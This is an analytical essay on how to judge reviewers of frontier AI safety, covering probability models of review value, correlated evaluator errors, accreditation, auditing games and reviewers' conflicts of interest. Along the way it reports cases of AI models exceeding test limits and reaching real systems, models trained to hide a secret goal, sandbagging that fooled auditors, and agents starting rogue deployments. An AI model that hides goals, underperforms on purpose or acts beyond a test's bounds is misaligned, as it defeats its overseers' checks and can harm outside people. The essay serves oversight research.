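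Suppose a bank is 80% confident that a model is safe. It will gain $1 million from using the model if it is safe and lose $3 million if it is not. With no review, the bank expects to gain $200,000, so it buys. If it buys only after a pass from a reviewer with an even chance of being good, it expects to gain $445,000. The expected gain is higher because a fail lowers the bank's confidence to about 30%, and the bank then doesn't buy.

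A fail makes the bank less sure of its call. Before the verdict, it had a 20% chance of being wrong if it called the system safe, and now it has a 30% chance of being wrong if it calls the system unsafe. But only 13.5% of verdicts are fails, and a pass makes the bank more sure. Averaged over both verdicts, its chance of making the wrong call falls from 20% to 14.5%.

Good's proof extends this to any decision. Without the evidence, a person must choose one action and stick to it whatever the verdict would have been. With the evidence, the person can choose the best action for each verdict separately. Choosing the same action every time is still possible and gives the same expected result as before, so the freedom to vary it cannot lower that result. If k stands for the possible verdicts, j for the available actions and EU for expected utility (the average value of an action's results, weighted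 by their probabilities), then

Σₖ P(k) · maxⱼ EU(j | k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(k) · EU(j | k)

The two sides are equal if no verdict would change the decision. For example, a power-grid operator might gain $1 million from buying a safe model but lose $10 million from buying an unsafe one. It would need to be about 91% confident that the model is safe before buying. A pass from the half-trusted reviewer leaves it only 87.9% confident, so it will not buy whatever the verdict, and the review neither helps nor harms it.

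In the early 1950s, David Blackwell proved that if one source of evidence amounts to another with random noise added, anyone free to choose should prefer the cleaner source, whatever they stand to gain or lose. The poor reviewer in the model produces only noise, so the bank and the grid operator should both want a higher q. They might disagree about whether a strict reviewer who fails many safe systems is better than a lenient one who passes many unsafe ones, because neither is a noisier version of the other.

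The theorem assumes that the evidence is free, but reviews are expensive. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even an audit at their lowest level might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The bank would gain only $245,000 from the review, so it would not buy one on its own, though several buyers could share the cost.

A more awkward assumption is that the observer can put a number on q. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's result does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs, given plausible rules for how such people make decisions. An observer with no idea whether the reviewer is good could conclude only that the chance of safety is between 80% and 97.4% after a pass, and between 18% and 80% after a fail. Suppose the bank is such an observer and judges each option by its worst case. It will not buy after a fail, because the reviewer might be good. But if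 the reviewer is in fact poor, the fails are random, and a bank that follows them expects $190,000, compared with $200,000 from buying without a review. Judged by its worst case, the free review is therefore worse than no review. This is a weak reason to reject review, because the loss is small and the decision rule is extremely cautious, but many people really are unable to put a number on q.

### How review can do harm

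Suppose the grid operator wrongly believes that the half-trusted reviewer is certain to be good. It treats a pass as 97.4% assurance and buys, expecting an average gain of $560,000 for each system reviewed, but it loses an average of $290,000. Without a review, it would not have bought. Cautious buyers are most exposed to this false assurance, since a less cautious buyer like the bank would have bought the system anyway.

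Review can also change how developers behave. A developer that expects an easy review may take less care while it builds a system, and one that has passed may release the system more widely or relax its other safeguards. In the model, suppose developers who expect a half-trusted review take so much less care that the share of safe systems falls from 80% to 69%. Even after a pass, the public would be only about 80% confident that a system is safe, the same as before anyone proposed a review. Brundage and colleagues warn of a similar legal bargain, in which companies get broad protection from liability in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors. They think this would make things worse for almost everyone.

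Good's theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that looking at the evidence has no effect on what there is to find. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* includes a case where that assumption fails. A reliable predictor puts $2 in a white box if she expects you not to look out of the window, and $1 in a black box if she expects you to look. You can take only one box. By one standard way of calculating, looking leaves you worse off on average, even though it is free. The assumption also fails in the more ordinary case of a developer that prepares for an inspector.

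The effect on developers can also be good. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) models sellers who choose the quality of their products. A certifier gives buyers better information, which gives sellers a stronger reason to make good products, although quality is still lower than it would be if buyers knew everything. This suggests that review could raise s as well as detect unsafe systems. This benefit depends on buyers learning something from the certificate, because developers gain no advantage from being careful if the reviewer passes everyone.

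A reviewer with legal power can do harm even if nobody overrates it, because people cannot ignore its verdict. Out of 1,000 systems, a good reviewer able to block releases would stop 180 unsafe ones and 40 safe ones, while a poor reviewer would stop 10 unsafe ones and the same 40 safe ones. A board more competent than one leading project would meet Yudkowsky's condition but could still impose mistakes like these on all the other projects.

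However, if the developer can ignore a fail and release a dangerous system anyway, the verdict protects only people who can choose whether to use the system, and not others whom it might injure. The case for giving a reviewer power is strongest where the harm would fall mainly on people without that choice, but it requires a higher q than the case for letting the reviewer publish an opinion.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

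The natural response to doubt about a reviewer is to ask another one. Suppose two good reviewers each have a false-pass rate of 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both will pass an unsafe system 1% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, both will pass it 10% of the time, and the second reviewer has added nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for cases in between. With error rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation of ρ between the errors,

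P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

If both rates are 10%, this comes to 1% plus 9% times ρ. A fairly mild correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, almost four times the 1% rate for independent reviewers.

Even reviewers with varied backgrounds can share mistakes if they run the same tests, or if the developer gives them all the same incomplete records. How they are chosen also matters. If whoever picks reviewers from the half-good pool picks either two good ones or two poor ones, two passes raise confidence to only 88.8%, compared with 87.9% after one. If the second reviewer's quality did not depend on the first's, two passes would raise it to 92.9%. Appointing a reviewer independently may therefore do more for the public than getting a second opinion from the same source.

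Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the limit on how much information many related sources can add is often remarkably low. In a simple case, where n sources are equally precise and every pair of errors has the same positive correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of n/(1+(n−1)ρ) independent sources. That number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many sources there are.

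More data exists on AI models than on human reviewers of AI, and it is relevant because developers and evaluators often use one model to check another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, and three people at 0.2 would be equivalent to about 2.1. These models are no longer the newest, but more capable ones may not be more independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found especially high correlations among accurate models and among models from the same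 developer.

Choosing a checker from another developer helped little in experiments by Gorbett and colleagues. They had 15 models judge whether claims were true, and used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates mattered about as much as the correlation. If human reviewers are similar, a more accurate second reviewer could be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different background.

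### Who certifies the certifiers

Accreditation is meant to raise q by keeping out poor reviewers, but the accrediting body may itself be incompetent. Suppose it approves every good reviewer, along with one in ten poor ones if it is competent and every poor one if it is not. If there is an even chance that it is competent, accreditation raises q from 50% to 65%, and confidence in a pass from 87.9% to 90.4%. If another body of the same doubtful quality vets the accreditor in the same way, confidence rises to 91.5%. Further layers bring it closer to a limit of 92.6%, well below the 97.4% that a pass from a reviewer known to be good would give.

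Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members. The non-profit would be the final check on auditors, but people who distrust those governments will still distrust the verdict. The proposal is more convincing where the overseer would check the audits themselves, for instance by having another auditor repeat one with the same access. Even then, both auditors might make the same error.

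To stop the regress, somebody has to judge reviewers by something other than another person's opinion, such as their record. In the model, a good reviewer fails 22% of systems and a poor one fails 5%, so a single fail raises the chance that the reviewer is good from 50% to 81%, while ten passes in a row lower it from 50% to 12%. A published criticism is therefore some evidence that a reviewer does not pass everything. For example, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

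But a reviewer who failed systems at random would also look discriminating by this measure. To tell the difference, people need to know which verdicts were correct. Serious accidents are rare, so a false pass may go unnoticed for years, and if a fail stops a release, people may never find out whether the system was dangerous. Concern for reputation is therefore a weak guarantee, although according to *Intermediaries Revisited*, writers on law and economics usually claim that it makes certifiers nearly infallible. Outside credit rating, legal scholars have paid little attention to how certification markets work in practice.

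People can detect some mistakes without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims in which exactly one had to be true, such as the claims that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must have made the same error. The same test would work on a reviewer who approved two incompatible safety arguments. It cannot detect a reviewer who consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, and a reviewer who has learned to be consistent will mostly make that kind of mistake.

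Testing candidate reviewers against known answers can expose a poor one. Suppose a candidate examines a system with a known dangerous flaw, perhaps one the examiners planted, and that a good reviewer finds the flaw 90% of the time and a poor one 5% of the time. One success raises q, the probability that the candidate is a good reviewer, from 50% to 95%. Confidence in that reviewer's later passes rises to 96.3%, higher than an endless chain of the doubtful accreditors could raise it. The examiners know where the flaw is, so they need not be better reviewers than the candidate, but the flaws they choose must resemble the ones that matter in real systems. A reviewer who can find a stolen password in a log may be no good at recognising a model that behaves well only during tests.

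## How to tell whether reviewers are competent

Hospitals can compare surgeons by how many of their patients die, and insurers can compare boiler inspectors by how many of the boilers they approve explode. Nobody has figures like these for reviewers of frontier AI, so anyone choosing a reviewer has to rely on less direct evidence.

### Why credentials are weak evidence

A credential is most informative in a field where people have had time to work out what the best practitioners know and how to teach it. AI evaluation is a young field. METR grew out of a team that started work in 2022, and the British government founded what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. Even their most senior staff gained much of their experience on models that are now obsolete.

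An examining board would also need agreed answers to mark candidates against. Cotra, who works at METR, is wary of audits because the field lacks settled measurements, and exams would have the same problem. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. But it is hard to tell whether a model with a good score has good aims or has learned in training how to do well on such tests. Two reviewers could disagree about what the score means, and the board would have no textbook answer to mark them against.

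Mistakes may also stay hidden. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an automated search of about 141,000 test transcripts found three such incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic noticed the missed set in August, and only because it was assembling files for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is reassuring, although it relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour.

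ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers a certificate in auditing AI. An exam of that kind can show that a candidate knows the rules and the vocabulary, but practical exams are more informative. Candidates for the Offensive Security Certified Professional, a well-known qualification for people who test computer security, have just under 24 hours to break into a set of machines. Anyone who passes can break into machines, but may not know how to find out whether a model is hiding its abilities.

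### Accreditation and proficiency tests

Accreditation applies to an organisation, not a person. The usual standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. Assessors from an accreditation body visit the laboratory and watch its staff at work. They check that the staff have the right training, that the methods measure what they are meant to, that the laboratory can estimate the uncertainty in its results, and that its records would let someone else repeat the work. The laboratory is then accredited only for particular tests, so one accredited to measure lead in water cannot claim to be accredited for measuring mercury.

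A related standard, ISO/IEC 17020, covers inspection bodies, whose work depends more on professional judgement. An inspector might examine a lift and decide whether it is safe to use. The 2012 edition classes these bodies by independence, and those in the most independent class may not design, make or use the things they inspect.

Much of this would suit AI evaluators, because some of their worst mistakes have been ordinary operational errors. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An assessor might have prevented this by asking how the laboratory confirmed that its test networks were sealed.

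Tests of AI models would be much harder to validate. A chemist can validate a test for lead on samples with a known lead content, but nobody has a reference model with a known willingness to deceive, so an accredited evaluator could follow its procedures perfectly and still measure the wrong thing.

ISO/IEC 17025 also requires laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories and gives each a score,

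z = (x − X) / σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the value the organiser accepts as correct, and σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score of 3 or more in either direction is a failure.

Suppose ten evaluators test the same model on the same 100 hacking tasks. The model solves 60 on average, so the organiser uses 60 as X and sets σ at 5. An evaluator that reports 42 scores −3.6 and one that reports 78 scores +3.6, so both fail. The first may deserve to, since a broken tool or poor instructions can make a capable model look weak. But the second may be the only one that got the model to do its best. A test of a dangerous ability gives only a lower limit on what the model can do, so the organiser should compare evaluators with the highest result that others can reproduce, not with the average.

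Governments have taken some steps towards comparisons like this. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, has written a guide to good practice for outside evaluators, which AISI expects to make evaluations easier to compare. When the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model in 2024, they found that small differences in method could affect the results. Common methods would remove some of those differences, but agreement between evaluators wouldn't prove they were competent, because they could all be using the same bad method.

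### Repeating the review

A second team can repeat a review without seeing what the first team found. If the teams contradict each other, at least one has made a mistake. If each team lists the faults it found, the overlap between the lists gives an estimate of how many both missed.

Suppose one team finds 10 faults in a model, another finds 8, and 4 faults are on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, which suggests that it finds about 40% of all faults. Its 8 faults would then be 40% of a total of 20. The teams have found 14 different faults between them, so about 6 remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

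The estimate is too low if some faults are much easier to find than others, or if both teams run the same tests and so miss the same faults.

It also helps if neither team has a stake in the result. In a separate case, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI and Anthropic each investigated and published their findings together. But each had a reason to emphasise the other's part in what happened, because AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and Anthropic had trained the model. AISI has since changed its practice on internet access.

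A full second review is expensive. As a cheaper alternative, Cotra suggests that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can so that outside scientists can check the reasoning. She argues that this would make it much easier to tell which evaluators are competent, and harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. METR's report on the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face comes fairly close to this. It has an appendix on methods but does not include the prompts or code, so a reader can judge whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence it presents but cannot rerun the analysis.

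### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a flaw in a model and another group tries to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran the best-known one and reported it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025).

The organisers planted a secret goal in the model as the flaw. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second AI that scores the first one's answers. Reward models have biases, and a model can learn to exploit them instead of giving good answers. The organisers invented 52 such biases. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it does not belong. The organisers generated realistic documents that described the biases as research findings, and trained the model on them until it treated the biases as real.

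They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 biases. It also began to exploit the other five, although nobody had rewarded it for that. This was good evidence that the model had learned a general goal, to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, rather than 47 separate habits. The organisers also trained it not to reveal the goal when asked.

Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing the goal or how the organisers had trained it. Three teams could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the goal, one of them in about 90 minutes. The fourth could only query the model and did not find the goal.

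The successful teams provoked odd behaviour in conversation, searched the training data for an explanation, and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. In a later study by researchers who knew the answer, one trick that worked was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation. This worked because the organisers had trained it to keep the secret only when it spoke as the assistant.

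The game supports the case for deep access, but only one team worked without it, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The training data also contained documents describing the invented biases, which was a large clue. There would be no such documents if a model had picked up a bad goal by accident. Because every team examined the same flawed model, the game could not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless one.

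Human teams can play a particular game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI auditors can start afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to an AI agent. A single investigation found the hidden goal 13% of the time, rising to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. These agents were much less reliable than the human teams with full access, but they could make far more attempts.

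The number of attempts matters because one success can be luck. A reviewer who finds ten out of ten planted flaws could still, at the usual 95% confidence, miss as many as 26% of such flaws in the long run. Finding thirty out of thirty would bring that limit below 10%. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is large enough for tests on this scale. It has 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, which the models do not admit to when asked. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did little to help an AI auditor reach the right answer. Flaws planted with synthetic documents were easier to find than flaws planted with examples of the behaviour, so a reviewer's score depends partly on how the flaws were planted.

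Auditors did worst when models were sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an experiment led by AISI researchers, one group prepared five models, some of which sandbagged. The auditors could not reliably tell which ones did, even when they could inspect the models' internals. Some sandbagging models imitated a weaker model so well that their answers showed no sign of it.

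Later analysis found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct example of the task restored its full performance. This was only a partial remedy, because the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. That drawback is minor for a reviewer who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be, since the training brings out the ability either way.

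### METR's doubts about a low-risk verdict

Sandbagging matters because reviewers often judge a model safe on the grounds that it is not capable enough to do much harm. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, and the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR therefore relied on past trends and a little information from Anthropic, and concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had also observed the model occasionally misreading subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, choosing poor measures of success.

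Mythos 5 was also one of the main models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. One section argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their makers did not intend, was low. Two of its eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as the models having stronger hidden capabilities than it believes or recognising tests more often than it thinks.

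Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review of that section "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

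METR's reviewers were also not confident that the assessment's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Since they had only Anthropic's report to go on, this doubt applies to their own conclusion as much as to Anthropic's. In effect, they agreed with Anthropic and gave the models a pass, but their more important finding was that the false-pass rate might be high.

The argument from limited capability will also fail once models become capable enough, and it assumes that the models were not sandbagging. The weaknesses METR saw in June support the argument, but the sandbagging experiment suggests that even good auditors might not recognise a model that was only pretending to have such weaknesses.

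METR had extensive non-public data for its November review, which makes that low-risk verdict more convincing. But the November review was about a different danger, automated research, and came from the same organisation, so it was not a second opinion on the October one.

The doubts METR expressed should probably raise its standing as a reviewer. A less competent reviewer could have read the same report and reached the same verdict without expressing any doubt.

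### A setup error in a British cyber test

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, reports a striking result that was complicated by AISI's own mistake. It describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI had reviewed the network's design for security and planted no way in, because it wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could find one by themselves.

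GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison model, failed every time (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). AISI had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

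However, AISI disclosed that a setup error had given the models more access at the start than it intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) mentions the error alongside two other limits on the result: AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was defending the network. Those two conditions make clear that the test measured what the models could do with their safeguards off against an undefended network. The error makes the result harder to interpret, because AISI wanted to know whether a model could find a complete route into the network, and these models may not have needed to find the first part.

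More runs would not have solved this. Twelve successes out of twelve imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time, but only on a network with the same mistake in it. The comparison between models is more robust. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed every time, the newer models must be far better at the rest of the attack. Repeating the test from the intended starting point would show how much the error mattered. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, so computing costs would hardly be an obstacle.

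This error may have made the models look more dangerous than they were. An error in the other direction, such as a broken tool that stopped a model halfway, could produce a false pass. It would also be less likely to come to light, because people look for mistakes in a test more often when a model unexpectedly succeeds than when it fails as expected. It is therefore useful to ask evaluators how they check results that nobody found surprising.

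### Standards for evaluators

A common standard could reduce some of these problems. The AI Evaluator Forum, which organised the open letter on embedded evaluators, published one called AEF-1 in late 2025. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, its access to the system and its freedom to report what it did. Even a skilled evaluator may be unable to do good work without these conditions. But an evaluator could meet all of them and still choose a poor test, so compliance with AEF-1 is weak evidence of competence.

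A standard that also prescribed the tests would be more informative for a while, but Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that it would soon go out of date. Within a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to handle images. Early in 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a language model to carry out plans with many steps. People had assumed that models that only produced text could not do this, so no developer's internal audit had tested for it. Tests also lose their value when developers learn what is in them. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark for which OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers.

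NIST, the American standards agency, responded to the pace of change by proposing an AI testing standard that would provide a general framework without recommending specific methods. Such a standard can stay valid for years, but it leaves evaluators free to use bad methods.

Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board that would keep revising the standards for audits, much as accounting boards do for company accounts. Its members would include developers, regulators and people whom AI might harm. Under its standards, auditors would examine how a company trains and governs its models as well as the finished product. They would also report every serious failure, even if the developer had since fixed it, because a company that expects auditors to find its mistakes has already failed to build a safe system. Manheim and colleagues would treat the lack of any record of a developer catching its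 own failures before an audit as a warning sign.

The board must update its standards quickly for the proposal to answer the objection that fixed standards go out of date, but accounting boards can be slow to do this. The American board issued new rules on expected loan losses in 2016, eight years after the financial crisis exposed the weakness of the old ones. Frequent changes could also produce rules that contradict one another. Manheim and colleagues reply that contradictory rules already exist, and that no body currently has the authority to declare any of them obsolete.

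A board could avoid some of this by setting a level of performance instead of a method. For example, it could require reviewers to find nine out of ten planted flaws in models they had never seen. The board could then replace the flaws every few months without changing the rule. It would need people who can plant realistic flaws in frontier models, and many of those people work for the developers.

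## Whether reviewers can be trusted

A skilled reviewer who finds a dangerous flaw may have reasons to play it down, and even an honest one may let the details leak. Choosing reviewers for their skill doesn't remove either risk and may increase the first, because people often learn how frontier models work by working for the companies that build them.

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) quotes a standard definition, under which a person has a conflict of interest if they must exercise judgement for someone else and have an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable than usual. The interest can be money, loyalty or emotion. Someone with a conflict may still judge fairly, but the people who rely on the verdict usually cannot tell whether they have. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues surveyed economists and a representative sample of Americans for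 *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2024). On average, a conflict cut respondents' trust in an economics paper's conclusions by 30%.

### Ties that can bend a verdict

A reviewer who owns equity in a developer has a financial stake in the verdict. If a bad verdict would lower the developer's share price by 5%, a reviewer with $1 million of its shares would lose $50,000 by publishing one. Brundage and colleagues write that many frontier AI experts hold such equity, and that former employees of private companies may find it hard to sell at short notice. Reviewers may also own shares indirectly, through index funds, but they usually have much less at stake. If the developer made up 2% of a $1 million holding in a fund, the same fall would cost the reviewer $1,000.

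A past job at the developer can leave a reviewer with friends there, or with a grudge. The hope of a future job there is harder to detect because there may be no record of it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the standard for outside evaluators, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. He also thinks the standard is too lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues. In his example, an imaginary founder gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and starts an evaluation organization with money from their father, who also backed the company. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. The example is exaggerated, but declaring pending job offers would take evaluators almost no effort.

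Declarations do much less about a reviewer's dependence on the developer for future access. METR is unusually frank about this dependence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study whether their internal AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but could not make them highly robust. It also disclosed that its need for good working relationships had affected its decisions. It seldom objected to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and these choices did not necessarily change them, but a customer deciding between two developers would have wanted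 the comparisons.

Beliefs about AI risk can also influence a verdict. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may read an ambiguous result as a warning, and someone who thinks the danger is fanciful may not run the test at all. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, complains that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members developed with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in existential risk. On the other side, an article called for more evidence before far-reaching regulation, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises it for not disclosing that five of its seventeen authors had business affiliations in the industry.

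Reviewers can sell shares to remove a financial conflict of interest, but they can't dispose of their beliefs, and excluding everyone with a firm opinion would leave few people who had thought about the subject. However, a verdict is more convincing when it goes against the reviewer's known bias. METR's agreement that the risk from Anthropic's models was low is more convincing if METR tends to be pessimistic, and less convincing if it was worried about losing access.

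### How common the ties are

Brundage and colleagues don't say how many experts hold equity. The best available numbers are for academics, whom governments often ask for independent advice. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) examined faculty who had published at ACL 2022, a leading conference on language technology. Of those with information online, 66% had received industry funding, including 72% in the United States, 69% in China and 38% in Europe. Among American student authors, 81% had had some financial relationship with industry, so the next generation of reviewers may have at least as many ties.

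AI ethics researchers are not much more independent. *Big Tech Companies Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology* (2022) cites an estimate that 58% of AI ethics faculty at MIT, Toronto, Stanford and Berkeley had received money from large technology companies. The original study, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), searched for awards and grants at any point in a career, and separately for past jobs and company funding for graduate education. Its counts therefore treat a small prize from fifteen years ago the same as a large current grant. They show that a rule against any tie would exclude most of the field, but they are weak evidence of how many verdicts the ties would change.

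People also fail to disclose many of their ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) used public data to find industry ties behind 49% of the papers it examined, but readers could have identified a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Some of these omissions are probably innocent. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes authors who named their industry funders and then declared no competing interests, and suggests that researchers often think such ties are irrelevant to their work. Reviewers' own judgment of which ties matter is therefore a poor basis for deciding what to disclose.

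### Safeguards and their costs

A public register of reviewers' ties is the cheapest safeguard, and it works best when someone checks the entries and can punish omissions. The European Commission's (2025) rules for the scientific panel that advises it on AI require members to update their declarations of interest whenever their circumstances change. The Commission publishes the declarations, and its AI Office can dismiss members who break the rules. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one while they serve, but a grant from one that ended the year before would not automatically exclude them. That gap matters because most members are academics. Before the Commission appointed anyone, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that AI companies had invested heavily in academia to influence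 regulators indirectly.

A good disclosure explains how a tie could affect the work. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), three authors employed by Irregular state that several of the recommendations match services the firm sells and could enlarge its market. Two of them add that they own part of the firm. This disclosure lets readers treat those recommendations with caution, but it does not remove the conflict of interest.

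A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between a developer and a reviewer. The wait weakens old loyalties and gives reviewers less reason to please a future employer. It is a serious drawback in AI, however, because an engineer who leaves a developer and waits two years before auditing it will have outdated knowledge of its models. A ban on joining a developer afterwards also makes reviewing less attractive to people whom developers would pay very well.

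Restrictions on selling other services stop an auditor from, for example, designing a company's safeguards and then judging them. These restrictions would be awkward for firms like Irregular, which offers AI laboratories red-teaming and security assessments as well as audits. Limits on revenue from one client have a similar purpose. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields commonly treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. A firm that earned all its money equally from six frontier developers would get 16.7% from each and exceed either limit with every client. It could comply by finding customers elsewhere, but its staff would then spend less time on frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

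### Strict rules in a small field

Each safeguard removes some biased reviewers and some of the most capable ones. Suppose an expert with a conflict of interest passes 10% of unsafe systems when she judges honestly and 95% when the conflict sways her, while an independent but less experienced reviewer passes 40%. The expert will pass fewer unsafe systems than the independent reviewer unless the conflict sways her more than about 35% of the time. On these numbers, a rule that replaced her would often make the public less safe.

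The comparison overstates the expert's value in one respect. Experts who own shares in the same developer all have a reason to err in its favour, so adding a second one would help less than adding a second newcomer.

Brundage and colleagues try to keep both expertise and independence by applying different rules to different roles. Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit and should disclose indirect interests. Other members of the team may hold equity if they disclose it. Where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task. Auditors would have to justify any departure from the usual standards and disclose it prominently.

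This compromise is sensible for tasks with checkable results. A former employee could show the team where the training logs are, and a colleague could confirm that they are complete. It works less well if only the former employee understands the evidence. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor might be a "front" for a subcontractor who does the real work. They reply that this could happen under any rules, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Their reply is only partly convincing, because there is more reason to use a front when the best-qualified people are barred from the lead role. Many of Brundage's co-authors also work for organisations that evaluate AI, which would find very strict rules hard to meet. The compromise may still be right, and a larger pool of reviewers would make it less necessary.

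### The FrontierMath case

The non-profit research institute Epoch AI worked with more than 60 mathematicians to create FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules against leaks, such as not emailing the problems. Many did not know that an AI company was the sponsor.

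On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on the benchmark, where earlier models had managed about 2%. Epoch released a new version of its paper the same day, in which it thanked OpenAI for its "support" but did not say that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions.

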